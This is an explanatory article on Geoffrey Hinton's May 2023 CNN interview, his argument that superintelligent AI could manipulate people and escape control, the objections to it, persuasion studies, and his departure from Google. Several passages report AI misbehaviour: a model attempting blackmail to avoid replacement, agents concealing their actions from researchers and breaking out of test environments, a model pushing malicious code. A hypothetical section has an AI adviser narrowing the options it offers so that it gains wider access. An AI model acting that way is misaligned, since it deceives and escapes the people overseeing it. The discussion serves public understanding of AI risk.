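# Geoffrey Hinton's CNN interview with Jake Tapper, May 2023

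## What was the interview, and what led up to it?

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence, gave an interview to the CNN presenter Jake Tapper on 2 May 2023. The New York Times had reported the day before that Hinton, then 75, had left Google. On *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023), he warned that machines much more intelligent than people would be good at manipulating people and could escape human control.

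The Lead is Tapper's afternoon news programme. That day's edition opened with the standoff over the US debt limit and the dispatch of troops to the Mexican border, and Hinton came on at 4:42 pm Eastern time. The time stamps in CNN's transcript suggest that the conversation lasted about five minutes. Tapper first asked how AI could kill humans, and Hinton answered with the point about manipulation. Tapper then asked what anyone should do about it, whether Hinton wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers at Google, and what regulation should look like. Hinton offered few remedies. "I don't have a solution at present," he said, and he told Tapper that he was no expert on regulation. He was more hopeful about diplomacy, saying that China and the United States might agree to prevent a takeover by machines because both would lose, as in a nuclear war. When Tapper asked whether technology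 companies had too much money and power at stake to help, Hinton replied that they were the people most likely to see how to keep AI under control.

### Hinton's career

Hinton started working on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh, according to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023). A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The approach was out of favour for much of the 1970s and 1980s, but Hinton kept working on it.

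According to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, Hinton and his colleagues proposed backpropagation in the 1980s. Backpropagation compares a network's output with the right answer and works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

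In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that recognised images far better than earlier programs. SiliconANGLE (2023) credits this result with helping to start the industry's current interest in AI. Google bought their small company, DNNresearch, for $44 million in 2013. For the next decade Hinton worked part-time at Google and kept his post at the University of Toronto. Sutskever became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

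Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, after the interview. Tapper introduced him as the "godfather of AI", a name journalists had long used for him.

### Why AI was already in the news

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. In February 2023 Microsoft added a related chatbot to its Bing search engine. The Bing chatbot alarmed several journalists. It compared one of them to Hitler and threatened to hack banks, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023). In March OpenAI announced GPT-4, a more powerful model. Early testers and the company used it to draft lawsuits, pass standardised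 exams and build a working website from a hand-drawn sketch.

Two weeks after that announcement, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk, published an open letter. Its signers called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The pause was meant to give people time to design and implement safety measures, according to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. The first signatories, a little over 1,100 people, included Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed.

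Neither Hinton nor LeCun signed the letter, but DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) attributed its phrase about "profound risks" to Hinton, as if he had used it in the Times interview.

His reasons for not signing shifted a little with the audience. He told Tapper that a pause would not work because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", and because compliance would be very hard to check. To the BBC he added that in the shorter term he expected AI to bring far more benefit than risk, so development should not stop. Two days later he told a conference that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, according to Sara Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He doubted in all three answers that a pause could work, but it is less clear whether he thought one was desirable.

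### How Hinton's view changed

In 2021, Hinton was still much more frightened by lethal autonomous weapons than by "the prospect of robots taking over", which he thought was "a very long way off". CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* quotes these remarks from a commencement address he gave that year at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. He told the graduates that AI would make such weapons possible and would also improve healthcare.

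Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed Hinton at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to a copy of the video's description at the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), and CBS (2023) aired the interview on 25 March. Hinton said that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but that he now thought it might be "20 years or less". When asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was not inconceivable.

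In the Times report of 1 May, Hinton said he had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but "obviously" no longer did. That same day he told Ben Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview, that it might take 20 years or five. Later in the month, the figure in an NPR report on Connecticut Public (2023) was "maybe only five years".

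These estimates are not exactly comparable. The old one starts at 20 years in one account and at 30 in another, and "general-purpose AI" is not quite the same as a machine with greater general intelligence than a person. But Hinton's estimates clearly got shorter, with the low end falling to about five years.

Hinton described the change as abrupt. He told Tapper he was a scientist who had "suddenly realized" what was happening, and he used nearly the same word in an MIT Technology Review interview quoted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023). The dated statements suggest a slower change. The Times traced it to 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building systems using much larger amounts of data. The CBS recording predates the release of GPT-4 by about two weeks, so GPT-4 cannot have started the change, though it may well have sped it up.

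By Hinton's account, it started partly because PaLM, a large language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny. This "shocked" him, he told Lazarus. (In NPR's version, a Google chatbot appeared to understand a joke that Hinton had told it.) He concluded that this might be "a much better form of intelligence" than the human kind. He said he had believed for 49 of his 50 years in the field that brains were better.

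The other cause was how easily digital copies can share what they learn. A neural network stores what it has learnt in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Engineers can load the same weights onto many machines, train each copy on different material, and then combine the adjustments so that every copy gains what the others learnt. Hinton told the BBC it was "as if you had 10,000 people" and whatever one of them learnt, all the others knew. People can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to share knowledge by talking. Hinton's example at the conference was quantum mechanics, which takes "a long, painful process" to teach.

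Hinton told Lazarus that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Large language models have far fewer, but he said at the conference that they know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person. He asked Lazarus to imagine a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with the same rare condition.

This explains breadth of knowledge better than intelligence. Copies that pool their learning will hold more facts than any one person can, and Hinton said that GPT-4 already held far more. But he also told the BBC that its reasoning was not as good as a person's and that, as far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people. He relied on the trend to argue that machines would outthink us. He told the Times to "look at how it was five years ago and how it is now" and project the difference forwards.

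### The week of the interview

The conversation with Tapper was one of a run of appearances in nine days:

- Monday 1 May: The New York Times published its report online; the story was on the paper's front page the next day, as Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* notes.
- Monday 1 May: Lazarus interviewed Hinton at his home in north London, minutes after the Times story appeared, for the Spectator's issue of 6 May.
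- Monday 1 May: Hinton spoke to the BBC, which gives the day as Monday, although Taylor's article in Fortune has Tuesday.
- Tuesday 2 May: MIT Technology Review published its interview.
- Tuesday 2 May: Tapper interviewed Hinton on CNN.
- Wednesday 3 May: Hinton addressed EmTech Digital, the magazine's conference, in a half-hour session that MIT Technology Review's *The Future of Intelligence* (2023) lists for 1:30 pm; he spoke by video from home, Fortune (2023) reported.
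- Friday 5 May: Geoff Bennett interviewed him for eight and a half minutes in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023).
- Tuesday 9 May: Hari Sreenivasan interviewed him for Amanpour and Company, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023).

Amanpour and Company also featured Hinton on 2 May, the day of the CNN interview, but only in a BBC clip (PBS transcript, 2023).

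### The air date and the surviving record

The interview aired on Tuesday, 2 May 2023. CNN's transcript bears that date and the 4 pm hour. Jennifer Korn's CNN article, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, and Fox Business' *'Godfather of artificial intelligence' says AI is close to being smarter* also place it on Tuesday. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, wrongly wrote that it "aired May 3", a mistake that may come from CNN's website. A copy of CNN's story about Hinton's resignation, stored by the reference site Longterm Wiki, shows that CNN last updated the page at 6:15 am on 3 May. At the top is a video of 1 minute 18 seconds whose headline includes the words "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". A reader who saw the interview there on Wednesday could easily have assumed that it aired that day.

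The transcript is the fullest written record and covers the whole exchange, from Tapper's introduction to his thanks. CNN labels it a "rush transcript", meaning it may not be in its final form, and it contains mishearings. One important mishearing has Hinton offering "a few examples" of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, which would count against his own argument. Korn and BigDATAwire both have "very few examples", which must be right, because Hinton had told Lazarus the day before that he knew of only one such case, a mother and her baby. The transcript also has him worrying about AI being used for "manipulating electrics", where he almost certainly said "elections".

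Korn's article has cleaner wording but much less of the conversation. It leaves out the exchange about whistleblowers, the hope of an agreement between China and the United States, and the remark that technology companies were best placed to keep AI under control. Korn also ended the best-known quotation, about wanting to "blow the whistle", before Hinton admitted that stopping machines from taking control would be very hard and that he had no solutions. BigDATAwire printed most of that admission, along with the comparison to nuclear weapons, but not the questions about whistleblowers or the companies. The rush transcript, which contains errors, is the only written source for those two answers.

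## What did Hinton say about machines manipulating people, and does the argument hold?

Hinton's answer to Tapper's question about how AI could kill people was short. In Korn's quotations it comes to five steps:

1. AI may become much more intelligent than people.
2. It will then be "very good at manipulation because it will have learned that from us".
3. There are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.
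4. AI knows how to program, so it will find ways around the restrictions people place on it.
5. It will also find ways of "manipulating people to do what it wants".

Most of this argument concerns what a very intelligent machine could do. By saying "what it wants", Hinton also assumes that the machine would want something and would pursue it against people's wishes. Neither Korn nor BigDATAwire quotes him giving Tapper a reason to believe that, though he gave one in other interviews that week.

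### Why a machine would want control

On PBS News Hour on 5 May, Geoff Bennett asked Hinton whether a wish to manipulate people would require sentience. Hinton told him not to confuse the two issues. In the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, he explained the risk in terms of subgoals, the aims a system adopts because they help it reach another aim. For example, someone who wants to get to the airport adopts the subgoal of finding a taxi. Hinton said an AI that can set its own subgoals will notice "quite quickly" that more control makes almost every other goal easier to achieve. So people could give it a reasonable goal and it might still manipulate them into giving it more power.

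Hinton gave different accounts of how machines would come to have subgoals. On 2 May, Taylor reported his "nightmare scenario", in which a bad actor such as Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to create subgoals. At the EmTech conference the next day, Hinton said he expected somebody to build in that ability sooner or later, and Brown reports him saying that systems like ChatGPT already had it. The argument is much stronger without a bad actor, because ordinary commercial use is then enough to start the process.

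Hinton was still making the case in a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. On this account, greater intelligence removes the danger of crudely misreading an instruction, but it does not make the system care about people. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," Hinton said, and a much more intelligent AI would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

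This partly fills the gap in what he told Tapper. Control is useful for many goals, but a traveller who needs a taxi doesn't try to take over the taxi company. Whether a machine would go further depends on how open-ended its goal is, how much effort and risk seizing control would involve, and what limits its developers have managed to build in.

### Peas or cauliflower

To show how easy manipulation might be, Hinton asked Bennett to imagine offering a two-year-old a choice between peas and cauliflower. The child picks one without realising it doesn't have to have either. The parent has decided which options the child will think about, without using force or telling an outright lie, and the child believes it made the choice.

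An adult equivalent might be a company whose AI adviser presents two plans that both give the AI wider access to the company's systems, and never mentions a third that doesn't. The directors would debate the plans and vote, unaware that the AI had already decided the important question of whether to widen its access. This is what Hinton meant when he said that people "might not have a clue what's going on".

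The example is weak evidence that machines could manipulate adults. It assumes that the gap between AI and an adult will be about as wide as the gap between an adult and a toddler, which is the point in dispute. The parent also already controls the kitchen, and the child has nobody to consult, whereas adults can ask each other, wait, check and refuse. Even with these advantages, the parent often fails, because many two-year-olds refuse both vegetables. Hinton's one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, so the relationship between parent and child also provides a counterexample.

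His other example that week involved adults. He said it is possible to "invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself", apparently referring to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The attack shows how much a skilled human manipulator can already do, though the crowd was largely sympathetic to begin with.

### Objections to the argument

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, thought Hinton was describing a fantasy. "We can still unplug the servers," she said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, adding that data centres can flood or run out of cooling water. She also saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness".

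Hinton's argument requires only that a system pursue goals effectively, not that it be conscious. In his EmTech talk that week, he also answered the objection that people could unplug the servers, saying that machines that cannot pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers". Somebody has to decide to unplug the servers, and a manipulative machine would try to influence that person. According to the July 2025 summary of his episode of the One Decision podcast, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he explained why people could no longer simply switch AI off.

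Whittaker was right about the chatbots of 2023. Hinton conceded at EmTech that machines might need people for a while "to keep the power stations running", which gives people some leverage. But to use it, someone with the authority to act must notice the danger in time. An off switch, though a good defence against an openly hostile machine, is therefore much weaker against one that everybody trusts.

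Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, disputes the premise about motives. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he told the Financial Times, according to Business Insider. The reasoning goes back at least to *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), a Scientific American essay which argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. He repeated the point in February 2026 in ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), where he traced the human desire for domination to our being social animals who crave prestige. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," he said, adding that of course nobody would.

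LeCun and Hinton disagree less than their reputations suggest about whether machines will become superintelligent. LeCun expects them to, though not through large language models. The subgoal account already answers the point about instincts, because the machine Hinton describes uses power as a means to an end and gets no pleasure from it. The remaining dispute is whether developers can reliably build systems that don't take control even when doing so would help them achieve their goals.

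Some evidence now counts against LeCun's "only". Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that in 2025 a model tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced. Hinton told the Atlantic about AI agents that were given the task of exploiting a software flaw, worked together, and hid what they had done from researchers. Presumably nobody hardwired blackmail or concealment into these systems, though both cases fall far short of a bid for general control. As for restrictions, Ma reports that agents have broken out of supposedly secure test environments, and that some of OpenAI's incidents came after the company had added safeguards.

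Hinton's claim about control is harder to test because it rests on an analogy. There are few known cases of more and less intelligent beings to compare, and all involve animals with evolved drives. Among people, intelligence does not settle who is in charge. LeCun points out, as reported by The Decoder, that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. A defender of Hinton could reply that colleagues differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap he has in mind, and that a boss's authority depends on contracts, laws and habits that a far more intelligent machine might learn to exploit. That reply is reasonable, but it also concerns a case nobody has seen.

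Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer design behind today's language models, complained that warnings of this type rely on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Fortune, which quotes him, notes that Hinton has invested in Gomez's company, Cohere. Yoshua Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but more optimistic. Hinton partly agreed about the limits of speculation. He told Hari Sreenivasan on 9 May that the matter couldn't be left to philosophers, and that developers should be running "lots of little experiments" on control while they still had control, according to the PBS transcript. Hinton's analogy gives a reason to worry but doesn't help estimate the odds. His subgoal account is the stronger part of his case, since researchers can look for the behaviour it predicts.

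### What the persuasion experiments found

Researchers have since tested the claim that AI would be good at influencing people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

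When GPT-4 was given people's personal details, the odds that they would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they faced a human without those details. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 26.0% to 160.7%. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of comparisons. Without the details, it raised the odds by 21.9%, which could have been chance.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that the gap between GPT-4 with and without personal data was not statistically significant, after they found a calculation error and changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. The correction does not change the result against human opponents.

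A much larger experiment also suggests that personal data matters little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person added only 0.43 percentage points to its effect. Telling it to use facts and evidence made much more difference, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

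*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people with a £1 bonus gave an average of about 15 pence more of it to Save the Children after talking to AI than after talking to professional canvassers.

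AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Listeners mostly could not tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Hinton was right that AI would become very good at influencing people, at least in writing, and it did so within about three years. He pictured a machine that had read Machiavelli and knew people's weaknesses, but these experiments mostly show one that supplies more facts, or apparent facts, than anybody can check.

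A Google DeepMind team studied manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can examine. The team tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the other had a hidden goal but no such instructions.

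In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's messages contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. So did 8.8% of the second version's messages, even though nobody had asked it to use any. Both versions changed more minds than a set of printed arguments did, but the first was not significantly more effective than the second. It did do better on some measures in the finance and health tests.

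Participants in these experiments were not asked to give up control of anything important. Persuading someone to change their view on school uniforms, or to give away part of a £1 bonus, is very different from persuading an engineer to remove a safeguard. Even small actions do not follow reliably from opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 people in total. In the second, conversations with an AI raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

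The step from winning arguments to taking control is still the least tested part of Hinton's case. An engineer guarding an AI system would have colleagues, rules and some reason for suspicion, which the volunteers in the debating experiment lacked. But a machine trying to escape control would not have to stop after 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in that experiment, and it might need to win over only one person. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) says that researchers have acknowledged this threat but "not yet systematically studied" it. The paper cites one case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried during an evaluation to convince people working on an open-source project to accept malicious code.

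### Would an agreement with China work?

Hinton told Sreenivasan a week after the CNN interview that AI was too useful in medicine, materials and weather forecasting for anyone to stop developing it. This was another reason he refused to sign the pause letter, along with his doubts about China and about checking compliance. He called the proposal "completely unrealistic", though perhaps a sensible way to get media attention.

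Yet he also hoped that China and the United States would agree to prevent a takeover by machines. He told Sreenivasan that there was a precedent, since rivals had cooperated to prevent nuclear war even during the Cold War.

These answers are best reconciled by comparing what a country gains from breaking each agreement. Without that comparison they seem to conflict, because countries that can't trust each other to pause would have little reason to trust each other to keep a different promise about the same technology. A country that secretly ignores a pause gets ahead, so a pause needs inspection. A country that loses control of its own AI gains nothing, so each has a selfish reason to keep its systems in check and to share methods for doing so. An agreement to do those things could work with little inspection.

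But this only works if keeping AI under control doesn't mean building it more slowly. If it does, each government would again be tempted to cut corners, and the problem of checking compliance would return. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because everyone could see what a nuclear war would do, whereas LeCun and others doubt that a machine takeover is a serious possibility. Hinton's two answers are consistent if the agreement covers research on control, but much less so if it has to limit development.

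Hinton told Tapper that he had no solution, and the next day he told the EmTech audience, "I'm not sure there is a solution." He wanted money and people for the problem. He told Sreenivasan that about 99% of spending went on developing AI and 1% on its dangers, and that the split should be closer to half and half.

By September 2026 he had more specific advice. Ma reports that he wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, and that he compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. By then, leading AI companies were backing calls to slow development of the most advanced models. Hinton thought that was better than nothing but not enough.

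### The "maternal instincts" proposal

Hinton suggested a different approach in August 2025 at an industry conference in Las Vegas, which Egan covered for CNN. He said that companies' attempts to keep AI submissive would fail because much more intelligent systems would find ways around them. He argued that developers should instead give AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even after they could no longer control it. In GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*, he described the aim as making AI systems "care more about us than they do about themselves".

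The proposal turns the one exception to Hinton's rule about control, a baby's control of its mother, into a plan. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. The proposal also addresses a premise his answer to Tapper left unstated, that a machine able to manipulate people would do so. A machine that wanted people to flourish could be extremely good at manipulation and still not use it against them. Hinton argued that most such systems would choose to keep their maternal instinct, since they would not want people to die.

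Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to give AI maternal instincts technically. The comparison also implies that people would have limited control. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and she offers the choice of peas or cauliflower. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, called the idea "the wrong way to frame it" and said that no human should have to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI.

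Hinton himself had raised another difficulty two years earlier, when he told Bennett that many of the organisations developing AI are defence departments, and that they do not necessarily want kindness to people to be the first rule.

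## Why did Hinton leave Google before speaking, and was that the right way to warn?

Hinton left Google in the last week of April 2023. When the news came out on 1 May, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He added that "Google has acted very responsibly". CNN reported that he denied leaving in order to criticise the company.

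Hinton gave Lazarus a longer answer the same day. *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, a version of that interview in The Spectator's World edition, quotes him calling his reasons "complicated". He said that at 75 he found technical work harder because it meant remembering so many fine details. He also wanted to praise Google, and thought his praise would be "much more credible if I'm not there". He added that people who work for an organisation censor themselves even if nobody tells them to. He made the same points to the Guardian that week, according to a repost in Technology Times.

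Two years later, Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He said he chose only the timing so that he could speak freely, as he was about to address MIT Technology Review's conference. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety in any way he liked. According to Time, he had also turned down a policy role there, saying he had "never been very good at or interested in policy issues".

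Hinton was going to retire anyway, and Google had not silenced him, so the popular story that he quit his job to warn the world is only partly right. He was still working there in March when he discussed the risk of extinction with CBS. He held back mostly out of loyalty. He told Bartlett that saying things that would damage an employer "just feels wrong to me", even if he could get away with it.

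### Google's reply, and why this was not a protest

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, responded in a statement quoted in The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* that he had enjoyed his many conversations with Hinton and would miss him. He also said that Google was learning to understand "emerging risks while also innovating boldly".

People who resign in protest usually object to something their employer has done and hope to pressure it by leaving. Alex Turner, for example, resigned from Google in 2026 after trying, by his own account, to stop it from giving the US military almost unrestricted use of its models. Hinton had once done something similar when he left an earlier job in the United States over government funding of AI, according to The Spectator.

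He had no such complaint against Google. He told Lazarus that the company had held back its chatbots for a long time and released them only because Microsoft's deal with OpenAI left it "no choice".

But he qualified his praise. In another part of the Guardian interview, quoted in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023), he said that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but was still "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders", which was very different from doing the best for everybody. This overstates the law, since American courts give directors a lot of freedom to decide what is good for a company. His point about competition doesn't depend on the law, though, because the public can't rely on a company that is careful only until a rival releases something.

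That also weakens his claim to Tapper that people at technology companies are the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. They may well have the expertise, but by Hinton's own account they are under pressure to move faster than is safe.

### Was he blowing the whistle?

Hinton told Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", as Korn quotes him. A whistleblower normally discloses wrongdoing or danger they learned of inside an organisation. Hinton instead offered an expert's judgement about where the technology was heading. He revealed no internal document or hidden test result, and he accused nobody at Google of anything.

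A case closer to the usual pattern came in July 2022, when Google fired an engineer who had claimed that one of its unreleased AI systems was sentient. Google said he had broken its employment and data security policies. He did have inside information, but many AI researchers rejected the conclusion he drew from it.

Mohammad Hosseini, a postdoctoral scholar at Northwestern University and an associate editor of the journal Accountability in Research, objected to Hinton's choice of words. "This looks nothing like whistle-blowing," he wrote in West Hawaii Today, adding that a real whistleblower would tell the public what was happening inside Google. He contrasted Hinton with Timnit Gebru, a researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on large language models. Hosseini argued that her concerns were specific and that her paper made practical recommendations, such as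 weighing environmental and financial costs first and documenting training data carefully. He called Hinton's claim that AI would take over "vague and science fiction-y" and said Hinton had no solution to offer.

Hosseini is right about the word, but he assumes that Google had something to hide. If Hinton honestly thought Google had behaved well, he had no scandal to reveal. He could still have told the public more, as far as his duty of confidentiality allowed, about ordinary matters such as how Google tested its unreleased models or how much it spent on safety.

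The comparison with Gebru is less clear-cut than Hosseini suggests. Her paper cited 128 other works, and her team had sent drafts to many of the researchers it cited. It was an insider's criticism written for publication, not a leak. She came closer to whistleblowing afterwards, when she described how Google had tried to suppress the paper.

### What happened to Timnit Gebru

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and six colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title compares a large language model to a parrot that strings likely words together without understanding them. They warned that models trained on text from the internet would absorb its prejudices. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives an example from tests of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which completed "the man worked as" with a car salesman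 and "the woman worked as" with a prostitute. The paper also discussed the cost of large models and the risk that fluent text would mislead people.

Gebru told her side to MIT Technology Review that December. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told her to retract the paper. On Thanksgiving Day her manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that he had been told not to send her. According to Wired, which relied on Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the list included no specific edits. The objections included claims that the paper treated some topics "casually", that it was too bleak, and that Google had designed its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems the paper described.

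Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply and asked for a discussion. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her only to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

Rolling Stone India describes two emails that Gebru sent next. In the first, she offered to remove her name if Google made its review process more transparent and told her who had criticised the paper. Otherwise, she said, she would consider resigning. In the second, she told a group of women colleagues that Google was "silencing marginalized voices" and that they should stop writing documents because it made no difference. The next day, she learned from members of her team that she no longer had a job.

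Dean conceded that the paper "surveyed valid concerns about LLMs" but said that it "ignored too much relevant research". Google said that Gebru had resigned, while she said that it had fired her for the email to her colleagues. She had raised the possibility of leaving. But if Rolling Stone India describes the first email correctly, it is hard to call her departure a resignation, because she had not yet decided to go, and Google chose the date and cut off her account.

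By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her dismissal, along with 4,300 people outside the company. Dean apologised in 2021 for how Google had handled her exit, but the company never released the results of its investigation. Google also fired Mitchell in 2021. Hinton, who worked there throughout, made no public comment.

### Tapper's question and the criticism that followed

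Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hosseini quotes Hinton as saying that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that he thought it was "easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first". Hinton added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. His answer explains why he ranked the dangers as he did, but not whether he wished he had supported the whistleblowers.

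The remark about leaving first also fit Gebru's case poorly, because she had wanted to publish her research and keep her job. Hinton could afford to leave. He told Bartlett that he had joined Google at 65 because he needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties, and he stayed for ten years.

Meredith Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She told Fast Company that she never saw him at the rallies when she was organising employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if they are safe doing so, and that colleagues who stay silent while a company punishes critics are "tacitly endorsing" the punishment.

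She was just as angry about the word "existentially". She said AI was already harming Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that Hinton really meant those harms were not existential to him. She agreed that leaving before speaking out was easier, but thought it was less effective than organising, because employees who withhold their labour together can stop a project.

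Mitchell made a similar complaint to the Associated Press, in an article published by Fortune (2023). She was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position, and said it was a "privilege" to skip over discrimination and hate speech to worry about "something farther off". Others objected that Hinton and Gebru were treated differently. Thalen, in *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, notes that Gebru faced a wave of online harassment after she left Google.

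Hinton answered some of this later in 2023, when he told Rolling Stone that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had stayed out of the matter because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He still thought being replaced by a more intelligent machine was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, though he said these were "happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

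Hinton has the better argument about ranking the dangers, because people can consider one danger more serious and still deal with the other. His critics' stronger point is about attention. Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, reports that Gebru told the Guardian that talk of machines with minds of their own "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", which lets companies avoid responsibility. Hinton took this seriously, telling the Guardian that it might be best not to discuss existential risks at all if doing so distracted from the ethical problems AI was already causing, but he worried that keeping quiet could let the worst happen.

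His departure also made the warning more believable. When a Google vice-president says AI may become more powerful than people, it can sound like advertising or like a reason to restrict Google's rivals. Leaving weakened that suspicion, although Hinton still had money in AI through his investment in Cohere.

None of this explains his silence in 2020. People he trusted gave conflicting accounts, which was a fair reason not to judge whether Google had treated Gebru properly. But he could have defended the right of Google's researchers to publish criticism of its products without judging her case. Whittaker's point about safety also applies to Hinton's own cause, because a junior engineer who finds that an AI system is evading its restrictions needs the same protection as a researcher who finds that one is biased.

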